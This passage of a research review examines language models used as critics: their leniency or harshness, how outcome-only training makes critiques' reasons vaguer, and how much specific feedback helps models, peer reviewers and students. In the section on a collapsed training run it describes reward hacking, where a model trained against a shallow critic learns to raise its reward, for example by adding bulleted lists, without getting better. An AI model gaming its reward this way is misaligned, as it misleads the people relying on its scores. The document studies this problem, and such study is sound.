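When in doubt, some critics tend to approve and others tend to reject. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy et al., 2026), four models judged whether chatbots' answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human annotators had found 711 of the answers only partly consistent, but the models could only approve or reject them. A model's leniency score is the percentage of these answers it approved minus the percentage it rejected. Under the same prompt, the score was −24.6 for GPT-4o-mini, −10.0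 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +5.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast and +81.6 for Fanar, a model developed in Qatar.

Fanar's leniency came largely from its criterion. On the clear cases it recognised only 26% of the violations, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised this to 45%. By the formulas above, its criterion fell from 1.51 to 1.02, while its sensitivity rose only from 1.72 to 1.81. The examples seem to have made Fanar more likely to object but not much better at telling good answers from bad ones. The comparison is approximate because Fanar's safety filter blocked it from judging many of the answers.

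A lenient criterion is not always the safer bet. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every conclusion it was shown, but half of them were invalid, so its answers were no more likely to be right than a random guess. An experiment could test the safer-bet explanation by stating different penalties for false alarms and missed errors, then measuring whether the critic's criterion shifted accordingly.

### Critics that object too much

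The largest error in Jain and colleagues' study came from a critic that was too harsh. It judged 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus to be valid, while human experts judged 92.8% to be valid. A critic with Gemini 2.5 Pro's two rates would make the same kind of error, underestimating quality whenever more than about 74% of items were valid. If 92.5% were valid, for example, it would approve only 81% of all items. The critic with rates of 96% and 25% would overestimate quality until about 95% of items were valid.

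Harshness can also depend on how the work is presented. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the reviews always contained the evidence. The critics rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. But they also rejected good recommendations, particularly those that came with a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. The most affected critic's false rejection rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one.

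One reason for the false rejections was that some versions of the task didn't say which restaurant each review described. In those versions, about 60% of the false rejections cited this problem. Labelling the reviews reduced false rejections sharply, mostly in three models with downloadable weights, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. Even with labels, some critics still treated a claim as wrong when they couldn't confirm it. All five models were told to act as independent quality-control reviewers and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Such instructions may make rejection seem safer, though Chen and colleagues did not test a version without them.

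A critic can underrate one group of authors and overrate another. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. Compared with human raters, it gave lower scores to the teaching assistants' feedback and higher scores to the model's feedback. An average over both groups could make this critic look well calibrated.

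Critics also invent faults, as the open models in Zhang and Beheshti's study did when they objected to correct clinical notes. They can do this even when the work has real faults. Every student program in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong, yet of the 5,973 pieces of feedback that the experts labelled, 362 gave incorrect advice and another 91 referred to code that was not in the program. GPT-4's feedback was invalid 13.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude 3 Opus.

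## How training makes a critic's reasons vaguer

Some models give specific reasons before critic training and vaguer ones afterwards. Two kinds of training could cause this. In imitation, a critic learns to reproduce another model's critiques and may pick up that model's phrasing, layout and errors. In outcome-only training, a critic is rewarded only for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasons it gives. The evidence is more direct for outcome-only training.

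### Imitating another model's critiques

Many early specialised critics learned from OpenAI's models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5's annotations, and JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which learned from GPT-4's. *JudgeLM* (2023) compares its method to distillation, in which a student model mimics a teacher. All four were about as accurate as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their own test sets, but most of those tests resembled the training data.

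Imitation usually means supervised fine-tuning, which makes each word of the example critiques more probable and weights every word equally. If an example has 50 words of stock introduction and conclusion and 10 words about the actual error, five sixths of the words the student is trained on are stock text. The stock text is also easier to learn because it recurs across thousands of examples, while spotting the July mistake requires knowing when Australia has its winter. A student can therefore learn to write critiques that appear to identify an error even when it can't find one.

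*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a critic that first imitated example judgements, then learned from pairs of correct and incorrect judgements. In one test case comparing four models, only those that had gone through the first stage analysed the responses step by step in detail. Imitation alone was not enough to produce the right verdict, which only the model trained in both stages reached.

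Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, argue that flaws in GPT-4's critiques pass to the models that learn from them. They fine-tuned InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter model, separately on three widely used datasets of GPT-4 critiques. The table shows how well each fine-tuned model told correct answers from incorrect ones (F1 score) and how GPT-4 rated its written critiques, using human-annotated critiques as a reference.

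| Training data | Right-or-wrong F1 | Critique rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 3.73 |
| Auto-J | 67.8 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 4.42 |
| Feedback-Collection | 49.8 | 2.54 |

All three datasets made the verdicts much better, but two made the critiques worse. The two columns come from different benchmarks, so the tasks differ. The result for Feedback-Collection may also be unfairly low, because that dataset normally supplies the critic with criteria and a reference answer, but the researchers had their model write both.

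These ratings measure quality, not whether the student copied the teacher's phrases. Another comparison suggests inherited errors are only part of the problem. Lan and colleagues trained InternLM2 on critiques from each of four teachers, and on a merged set from which GPT-4 had removed or corrected the comments it judged flawed. The models trained on a single teacher's critiques were rated 4.84 to 5.07, and the model trained on the merged set was rated 5.17. If GPT-4's errors were the student's main problem, removing them should have helped more. However, GPT-4 may have overlooked its own errors both when it cleaned the data and when it rated the results.

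In the same study, the teachers' critiques of mathematics and code became less diverse when they had a reference answer, so the researchers withheld it for those tasks. A student trained on the more uniform critiques would presumably write more formulaic ones. To test this directly, one could count the repeated phrases in the teacher's critiques, then check how often the student uses them before and after training.

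### Could preference training favor typical wording?

After imitation, developers often use preference training, in which the critic learns from pairs of critiques with one marked as better. If whoever chooses between the critiques leans toward familiar wording, this stage would make the critic's wording more uniform. The usual objective rewards preferred critiques but penalises departures from the starting model, with a strength *β*. The ideal result is

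*π*(*c*) ∝ *π*₀(*c*) e^(*r*(*c*)/*β*)

Here *π*₀(*c*) is the probability that the starting model writes critique *c*, *π*(*c*) is the probability after training, and *r*(*c*) is the reward. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for typical wording, *α* log *π*₀(*c*). Among critiques that are equally good in other ways, the probabilities after training are proportional to *π*₀(*c*) raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. If the starting model uses a stock wording 60% of the time and a fresh one 40%, the stock wording rises to 69% when *α* equals *β*, and to 88% when *α* is four times *β*.

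This calculation assumes that the bias exists, so it isn't evidence that people or models have it when they compare critiques. Preference training can also improve critiques. In a second stage of training on their own dataset, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred critique had also led to better revisions, and the critic's rating rose from 5.71 to 6.07. Without this check, the rating fell to 4.84.

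### Why the right verdict is a weak test of reasons

In outcome-only training, the critic learns from critiques it writes itself rather than from a teacher's. It receives a reward of 1 if it chooses the response that people preferred and 0 if it doesn't. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a critic compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its "better structure". The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second was historically inaccurate. The critic still receives the full reward because its verdict matches the annotator's, even though its critique calls the inaccurate answer correct.

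A critic can also be right by guessing. Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem when models are trained on mathematics, and Wang, Wang and colleagues note that developers usually drop these questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do the same for a critic whose task is to choose between two responses.

The reward also can't distinguish two critiques that reach the same verdict. Two 2026 studies by researchers at Alibaba, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the critic write several critiques of the same pair and compares their rewards. Each critique gets an advantage:

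*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every word of a critique more likely if the critique's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the two answers about the seasons, and six of them correctly prefer B, the answer without the July mistake. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the six has an advantage of about 0.58. A critique that prefers B because "A puts the Australian summer in July" has the same advantage as one that prefers B because "B is clearer and more engaging". A critique that identifies the July mistake but still prefers A has an advantage of −1.73.

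Equal rewards allow reasons to become vague but don't explain why they would. Vague critiques may be slightly more likely to end in the right verdict. If they were right 76% of the time and specific ones 74%, training would gradually favor the vague ones. This could happen if looking for flaws sometimes leads a critic to reject the better response over a minor flaw, while a general impression predicts people's preferences about as well as looking for flaws does. Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, offer a related explanation: careful checking is only weakly related to the reward, so the critic abandons it for simpler cues that work nearly as well.

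### How reasons changed in a controlled experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this by training critics from two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on HelpSteer3, the dataset of expert comparisons. They trained each model in two ways that differed only in the reward. One version was rewarded for the verdict alone, while the other also had to give reasons that matched the experts'.

They then used DeepSeek-R1 as the checker to measure rationale consistency, the average share of the experts' reasons that a critic recovers. They published scores for one of the two models but did not identify which one.

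| Critic | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| After outcome-only training | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |

The score dropped by 16% on HelpSteer3 and by 30% on creative writing, which the training data did not cover. The HelpSteer3 drop is small in absolute terms, from about 1.1 points recovered to about 0.9 on a typical checklist of 4.4. The scores have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how much they would vary if someone repeated the training.

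The two versions earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, but the quality of the outcome-only critic's reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other version's, as measured by the score used to reward reasons. Monitoring only the verdicts would not have revealed this decline, which Wang and colleagues call rationale degeneration.

Outcome-only training also made the model's reasons less specific. Before training, most of them were grounded in evidence, though together they recovered only a quarter of what the experts had noticed. Training shifted them toward vague criteria and broad remarks about style.

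Of the seven flaws a reason can have, one-sided praise, which doesn't compare the two responses, increased the most, from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Reasons that concerned only style also became much more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the responses.

One-sided praise more than tripled, while rationale consistency fell by only about four percentage points on HelpSteer3. Both can happen because one-sided praise can still be specific, and it earns credit if an expert made the same point. The rise in one-sided praise therefore mainly shows that the critic had stopped comparing responses. The shift away from cited evidence is a better sign that its reasons had become more generic.

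### A second experiment with mixed results

Lai and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, rewarding only the verdict, with a different algorithm and a broader mix of data that included HelpSteer3. They measured spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the real difference between the responses. Each cell in the table gives this share before and after training.

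| Model | Test | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
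| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |

The larger model's reasons got clearly worse. On HelpSteer3, it reached slightly more correct verdicts after training, but correct verdicts with sound reasons fell from 44.5 to 40.1 per 100 comparisons, while those with wrong reasons rose from about 30 to 35. Spurious correctness rose by seven to nine percentage points on all three tests.

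The smaller model's spurious correctness hardly changed, falling slightly on HelpSteer3 and rising slightly on the other two tests. Its verdicts improved so much on RewardBench 2 that it more often gave a correct verdict with sound reasons. On this combined measure, the trained smaller model did better than the 14B model on RewardBench 2 and about as well on HelpSteer3, so outcome-only training had eliminated the larger model's lead on both.

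One possible reason is that the 8B model had more to learn about choosing the better response, at least on RewardBench 2, and learning this also improved its reasons. The 14B model's verdicts were already close to their final accuracy, so it had little to gain except through shortcuts. Two models are too few to test this idea. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the contrast, though probably not a rise this large on all three tests.

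Word counts from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared an outcome-only critic with one that was also rewarded for agreeing with human critiques. The outcome-only critic used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs on HelpSteer3's validation set, and the other used 4,436. The outcome-only critic relied more on "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", but also on "specific" and "detailed". The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether outcome-only training narrowed the critic's vocabulary or the human critiques widened it.

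### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

Vague reasons matter more if the critic relies on them to reach its verdict. If it picks a winner first and then writes a justification, the reasons may be poor even when the verdict has a sound basis. Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome-only training encourages critics to choose first, because a critic that had already chosen would write one-sided praise. They infer this from the text of the critiques and didn't test whether the choice came first.

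They also found that a critic's reasons don't automatically determine its verdict, even when it writes the reasons first. When they rewarded a critic only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the question more directly by having five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better. The researchers then added labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from traditional software. Because the text stayed the same, the labels gave no reason to change the verdict or the explanation.

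Under the simplest prompt, the models changed 76–85% of their verdicts when they saw the true labels after false ones. Explanations also changed when the verdict did not. In these cases, Mistral-7B's explanations matched the label it had been shown about 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's 25–35% of the time, while the other three models' explanations rarely did. Explanations that follow a meaningless label can't accurately describe how the texts compare.

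The researchers also report how much the explanations changed, as a distance from 0 to 1 between their embeddings. When the verdict stayed the same, the reported average was 0.75 to 0.81. Under their formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same summaries. The reported numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, so their size is best ignored.

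The order of writing made a large difference. The simplest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it. In another procedure, the models first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, each with a quotation, then scored the summaries from these notes alone and gave a verdict last. With this procedure, they changed only 5–22% of their verdicts when the labels changed.

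Part of the improvement may come from ties. Without labels, the models called 82–94% of the near-identical pairs a tie when they wrote evidence first, and almost none under the simplest prompt. But ties can't explain all of the improvement. A third prompt told the models to consider the four criteria but still asked for the verdict before the explanation. With this prompt, the models called a tie in 71–84% of cases without labels, yet they changed 76–82% of their verdicts when the labels changed.

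These results show that small models can write reasons that have little to do with the evidence, and that requiring the evidence first makes the verdict more stable. They don't show whether outcome-only training makes the problem worse, because Tapwal and colleagues did not compare models before and after it. Researchers could test this by replacing a critic's reasons with different ones just before it gives its verdict. If the verdict changed less often after outcome-only training, the critic would be relying less on what it had written.

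### Rewarding critiques for resembling one another

A reward can also depend on the text of a critique without checking whether the critique is specific. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained critics without human labels by rewarding them for being consistent. The critic writes eight critiques of the same pair of responses. The method combines the critic's current verdicts with the labels from earlier rounds to produce a provisional label. A critique earns 1 if its verdict matches this label and −1 otherwise. Another model converts the critiques into embeddings, and the critiques most similar to the rest earn an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label.

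This bonus could favor generic text, depending on what the critiques have in common, because the method compares only critiques of the same pair. If most of the eight mention the July mistake, the bonus goes to critiques that mention it. But five might offer stock praise while the other three each point out something different. If the similarity is 0.9 between any two stock critiques and 0.7 between any other two critiques, the stock critiques have an average similarity to the others of 0.81 and the specific ones 0.70, so the bonus goes to stock praise. A specific point would miss the bonus when only a minority of the critiques include it, which is when it is most valuable.

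The bonus can also have a large effect on training even though it is small. Liang and colleagues used GRPO, which in its standard form divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight verdicts match the provisional label and four critiques get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. The advantages are then 1 and −1, as large as if half the verdicts had been wrong. Without the bonus, all eight rewards would be equal and the critic would learn nothing from the group.

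The experiments don't settle the question, because they measured accuracy, consistency and length, not how generic the critiques were. The bonus raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on five benchmarks from 72.2% to 73.5%. With Qwen3-4B, rewarding the least similar half of the critiques lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 56.1% to 50.6% but raised it slightly on RewardBench, from 80.3% to 81.2%. So unusual critiques may often be unusual because they are wrong.

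One variant rewarded the critic for confidence in its own words, which is closer to rewarding typical wording. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 65.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to overconfident errors and increasingly uniform output, but they report no measurement of that uniformity.

The one published before-and-after example is mixed. A user asked whether "the NHI", meaning a national health insurance system, worked from the top down or the bottom up. Before training, the critic preferred an answer about Taiwan, which was the wrong choice. After training, it chose correctly and made the specific, useful objection that the Taiwan answer never stated its assumption that the user meant Taiwan. But it also called the other answer "accurate, well-structured, and relevant to the user's query", which would fit almost any good answer. Running the identification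 test on a large sample of critiques from before and after training would show which kind of comment had become more common.

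## What generic critiques cost the models and people who use them

A generic critique does harm only if its recipient would have done better with a specific one, which depends on what the recipient needs from it. A model revising its work needs a critique that identifies what to change. A model in training usually receives only the critic's verdict, not the reasons. People sometimes rely on a critique to find errors they would otherwise miss.

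### Separating specific feedback from a second attempt

Suppose that a model reads a critique of its answer and writes a better one. The critique may have helped, or the model may have needed only a second attempt. To tell these apart, researchers can run the same revision with different kinds of feedback:

- no feedback, only an instruction to try again
- generic feedback, such as a fixed sentence saying that the answer contains errors
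- shuffled feedback, written for a different response to the same task
- specific feedback, written for the response itself

When a model revises its work without feedback, any improvement comes from trying again. If generic feedback improves the revision further, that gain comes from the signal that something was wrong. The additional gain from specific feedback measures the value of specificity. Shuffled feedback, in which critiques are exchanged between pieces of work, has the same length, tone and vocabulary as the original feedback, so it shows whether those features alone explain the improvement. It also makes the swap test an experiment, because exchanging generic critiques should not make the revisions worse.

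In an early comparison of specific and generic feedback, Madaan and colleagues had a single model write an answer, critique it and revise it (*Self-Refine*, 2023). When the task was to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, the method scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Specificity mattered much less for making code run faster, where the scores were 27.5 with specific feedback and 26.0 with generic, and for inventing acronyms, where they were 56.4 and 54.0.

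*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback on lie detection in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. GPT-3 guessed which messages in 102 conversations were lies. GPT-4 commented on these guesses without knowing the answers, then used the comments to revise them. Judging by the reported percentages, the revised guesses had an F1 score for lies of about 0.30, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4 guessed without any feedback. When the comments were replaced with the words "No feedback.", GPT-4's revisions were little better than GPT-3's original guesses. Shuffling the feedback between conversations also lowered the score significantly.

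The drop with shuffled feedback overstates how much specific feedback helps compared with harmless generic feedback, because specific feedback can mislead when it is attached to the wrong response. In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly suggested that message 0 might also be a lie. The same advice attached to another conversation could cast suspicion on an honest message. The drop does show that the feedback was specific and that the reviser followed it. GPT-4's comments also proposed new answers, so some of the gain may have come from a second opinion on the messages rather than from criticism of the first answer.

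*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared no feedback, generic feedback and specific feedback. GPT-4o wrote a reward function, the code that scores an agent's actions during training, and revised it five times. The agent learned to build dungeon levels for a game, and the levels had to fit a short story. Specific feedback discussed the levels the agent had built, while generic feedback gave broad advice unrelated to them, such as minor changes to parameters. The table shows how well the levels fitted the story, from 0 to 1, for the first and sixth versions of the function.

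| Method of revision | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always revise the latest version | 0.293 → 0.309 | 0.344 → 0.365 | 0.162 → 0.284 |
| Return to the best version so far | 0.268 → 0.250 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.160 → 0.360 |
| Same, with other good versions as examples | 0.367 → 0.272 | 0.289 → 0.385 | 0.009 → 0.423 |

Baek and colleagues emphasise the last row, where specific feedback had the highest final score. It also had the highest in the second row, but the lowest in the first. Specific feedback produced the largest improvement under all three methods, but those runs also had the lowest starting scores, before any feedback could have affected them. They had more room to improve, and a very poor first version would probably have been followed by a better one anyway. The final scores had standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.33, so the 0.04 gap between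 specific and generic feedback in the last row means little. Overall, the experiment is only weak evidence in favour of specific feedback.

### When detail makes no difference

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found much less benefit from detail in puzzles and planning problems. The study tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, no two connected points may have the same color. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones.

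A program checked every answer, so the feedback was always correct. Depending on the condition, it told GPT-4 only that the answer was wrong, named the first error, or listed all the errors. In another condition, GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds in every column of results except the first.

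| Problem | One attempt | Repeated attempts, no feedback | Told only "wrong" | First error | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 28 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

For three of the four problems, naming the errors made almost no difference. Repeating the question produced most of the improvement, and with 25 attempts it did at least as well as any kind of feedback on those three. On graph coloring, GPT-4 scored 16% on its first attempt, 37% with detailed feedback and 40% when asked again without feedback. Comparing only the first two scores would make the detailed feedback seem necessary for the improvement.

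The exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87%, which is 27 percentage points higher than saying "wrong" and 19 higher than repeating the question. With 100 problems per condition, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same kind of detail did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic. A plausible reason is that GPT-4 understood a complaint about moving a block well enough to act on it, but not a complaint that the action "succumb" required a condition called "pain".

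A critique can also describe an error specifically without explaining how to correct it. In Game of 24, the program might report that an expression equals 12, but this gives little help in finding one that equals 24. In graph coloring, changing one point's color to resolve a conflict can create another conflict elsewhere. By contrast, the comment that the Australian summer runs from December to February provides nearly everything needed to correct the sentence.

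The checking program may explain much of the remaining disagreement between studies. Repeated attempts help if something can recognise a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the four kinds of problem, about the same as with one attempt. No program can certify that an essay is good or that a message is a lie, so a reviser can't rely on producing many versions and keeping the right one, and depends more on the critique.

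Generic feedback is also more informative when a question has few possible answers. A model told that "yes" is wrong can answer "no". Stechly and colleagues note that even a very simple program that never repeats an answer can solve a multiple-choice question with *n* options after at most *n* − 1 rejections. Tests of specific feedback should therefore use tasks with many possible responses, or they will overstate how useful "wrong, try again" is.

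A false critique can do more harm than a vague one. When GPT-4 critiqued its own answers in place of the program, it solved 3% of the Game of 24 problems, 2% of the graph coloring problems, 55% of the Blocksworld problems and none of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. It solved more of every type when the program's feedback was just a reliable "wrong". GPT-4's critiques of colorings mentioned connections that did not exist, and in a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. When a model revises its answers in response to critiques, a false rejection can lead it to replace a good answer with a bad one.

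These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier as revisers, and their results may not hold for current ones. A stronger reviser might make better use of a specific critique. It might also need the critique less, because it could find the error itself once told there was one. Anyone choosing a critic for a revision system should run the four conditions with the reviser that will receive the critiques.

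### A training run that collapsed

Vague reasons can't confuse a model that never sees them, but they may be a sign that the critic rewards the wrong things.

Lai and colleagues tested this in *R-Align* by training two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with Qwen3-14B as the critic and the other with RRM-32B, and keeping the rest of the setup the same. The critics' verdicts differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either. Their reasons differed much more. On HelpSteer3, for instance, spurious correctness was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B.

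The critic's rewards rose steadily in both training runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B continued to improve on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability, but the copy trained with RRM-32B got markedly worse. The RRM-32B copy was reward hacking, which means it learned to get higher rewards without getting better at the task.

Suppose a critic always prefers the response with a bulleted list, and the better response is the one with the list in 75% of a benchmark's pairs. The critic is then 75% accurate on that benchmark. A model trained against this critic soon learns to put a list in every answer, whether or not it is useful. The critic keeps rewarding lists, but they no longer indicate which answers are better. If the critic's reasons had mentioned only formatting, a reader could have spotted the problem, which the benchmark score did not reveal.

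In this example, the critic's reliance on a superficial cue produces both the vague reasons and the collapse. Vague reasons could also contribute to a collapse directly, if a critic writes them first and then bases its verdict on them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It can't even show that the difference in reasons mattered, because RRM-32B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B and was trained differently.

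Lai and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-8B with critics that shared a starting model but differed in their own training, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the effect of outcome-only training.

| Critic | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after outcome-only training | 44.6% | 57.6 |
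| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after outcome-only training | 46.9% | 59.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 53.9 on the same eight benchmarks before any of this training. Outcome-only training made the larger critic's reasons clearly worse, but the model it trained did about as well on average. That model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, was 51.7 instead of 58.6, while its scores on two other tests of general ability were four to five points higher. Worse reasons therefore do not always lead to a worse model, at least when the difference is this small. But critics that Lai and colleagues rewarded for sound reasons as well as right verdicts produced better models, with averages of 59.7 and 61.7.

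Lai and colleagues also calculated how well a critic's benchmark results predicted the average score of the model it trained. Across the three benchmarks, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of comparisons in which the critic gave both the right verdict and sound reasons. This gap depends heavily on one critic, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure. The combined measure still predicts better, but six critics are too few to be confident about a difference of this size.

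A stronger test would train two copies of one critic to equal verdict accuracy, with one giving sound reasons and the other vague ones. Each would then supervise several training runs, since a single run can go wrong by chance. Until someone does this, a high rate of spurious correctness is best treated as a reason to inspect a critic before training with it, and to test the trained model on something other than the critic's reward.

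### Asking reviewers to be more specific

The largest experiment on people concerns vague comments by human reviewers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, researchers randomly divided the 11,553 papers under review at ICLR 2025 into three equal groups, in which none, half, or all of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback.

About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper. It looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two instances of the model drafted suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Four automated tests then checked, among other things, that the feedback was constructive and did more than restate the review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could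 see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the 22,467 eligible reviews, and most of the others needed none. The great majority of the suggestions were for reviewers to make vague comments more specific, so the trial mostly tested that kind of advice.

| Outcome | Eligible for feedback | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who updated their review | 26.6% of those who received feedback | 9.4% |
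| Average increase in review length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' responses to them | 116 words | 110 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance rates between papers with at least one eligible review and papers with none was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of papers, runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the feedback could have had a modest effect on acceptance that the trial was too small to detect. The average change in reviewers' scores before the discussion did not differ significantly either.

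Reviewers adopted about 12,000 of the nearly 70,000 suggestions, according to an automated count by the same model that wrote them. In 100 blind comparisons, two AI researchers preferred the updated review to the original 89 times. They saw only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this figure covers only the cases where the feedback was most successful.

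The published examples show that longer comments are not always more specific. One reviewer objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers, including an appendix in one, and asked the authors to explain either how the algorithm behaves without the assumption or why their proof is hard to extend. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection or segmentation and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in these questions unchanged. They would fit many papers on image classification if the method's name were changed.

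In the trial, prompting reviewers to be specific led to slightly longer discussions. The researchers interpret this as greater engagement, and clearer criticism may have been easier to answer. But longer replies also mean more work for authors, and the trial did not measure whether their papers improved.

Some reviewers found the AI feedback on their reviews too general, the fault it was meant to correct. Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026). On a seven-point scale, respondents rated its relevance at 4.51, significantly above the neutral 4, but its constructiveness at 3.88. One wrote that the AI "can only provide some general suggestions" because it did not understand the details. Another found the repeated requests for actionable comments redundant. More experienced reviewers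 were less likely to revise their reviews. The sample was small and probably unusually engaged, since 57% said they had edited their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial.

### Students

The best available experiment on students compares substantive feedback with almost none. In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026), undergraduates wrote an essay on whether universities should require a course in artificial intelligence. A week later, they received feedback from a Qwen2.5 model, feedback from a teacher, or a generic message that did not discuss the essay. All of them then revised their essays, and two raters scored the revisions without knowing which feedback each student had received. The analysis covered 287 students.

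Substantive feedback from either AI or a teacher led to better revisions than the generic message, by about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI feedback did better than about 73% of the students who received the generic message. AI and teacher feedback were equally effective within the margin Liu and Shi had chosen, though the teacher's feedback motivated students more. Students who engaged more with their feedback wrote better revisions, but this doesn't show that engagement caused the improvement.

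The generic message served the same purpose as "try again" in the experiments on models, so the gain can't have come just from a second attempt. But the message wasn't a vague critique, so the trial doesn't show whether a comment like "develop your argument further" would have helped almost as much as detailed comments, made no difference, or even done harm. Liu and Shi cite a review of earlier research in which a sizable minority of feedback interventions lowered performance, particularly when they drew attention away from the task and to the learner.

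Researchers can't measure the effect of feedback just by asking students whether it helped. In the Estonian study of chatbot feedback, students did not reliably rate more specific feedback as more helpful. To measure how much vague feedback hurts students, researchers could add a group that receives a fixed set of plausible but vague comments, then compare its revisions with those of the other students.

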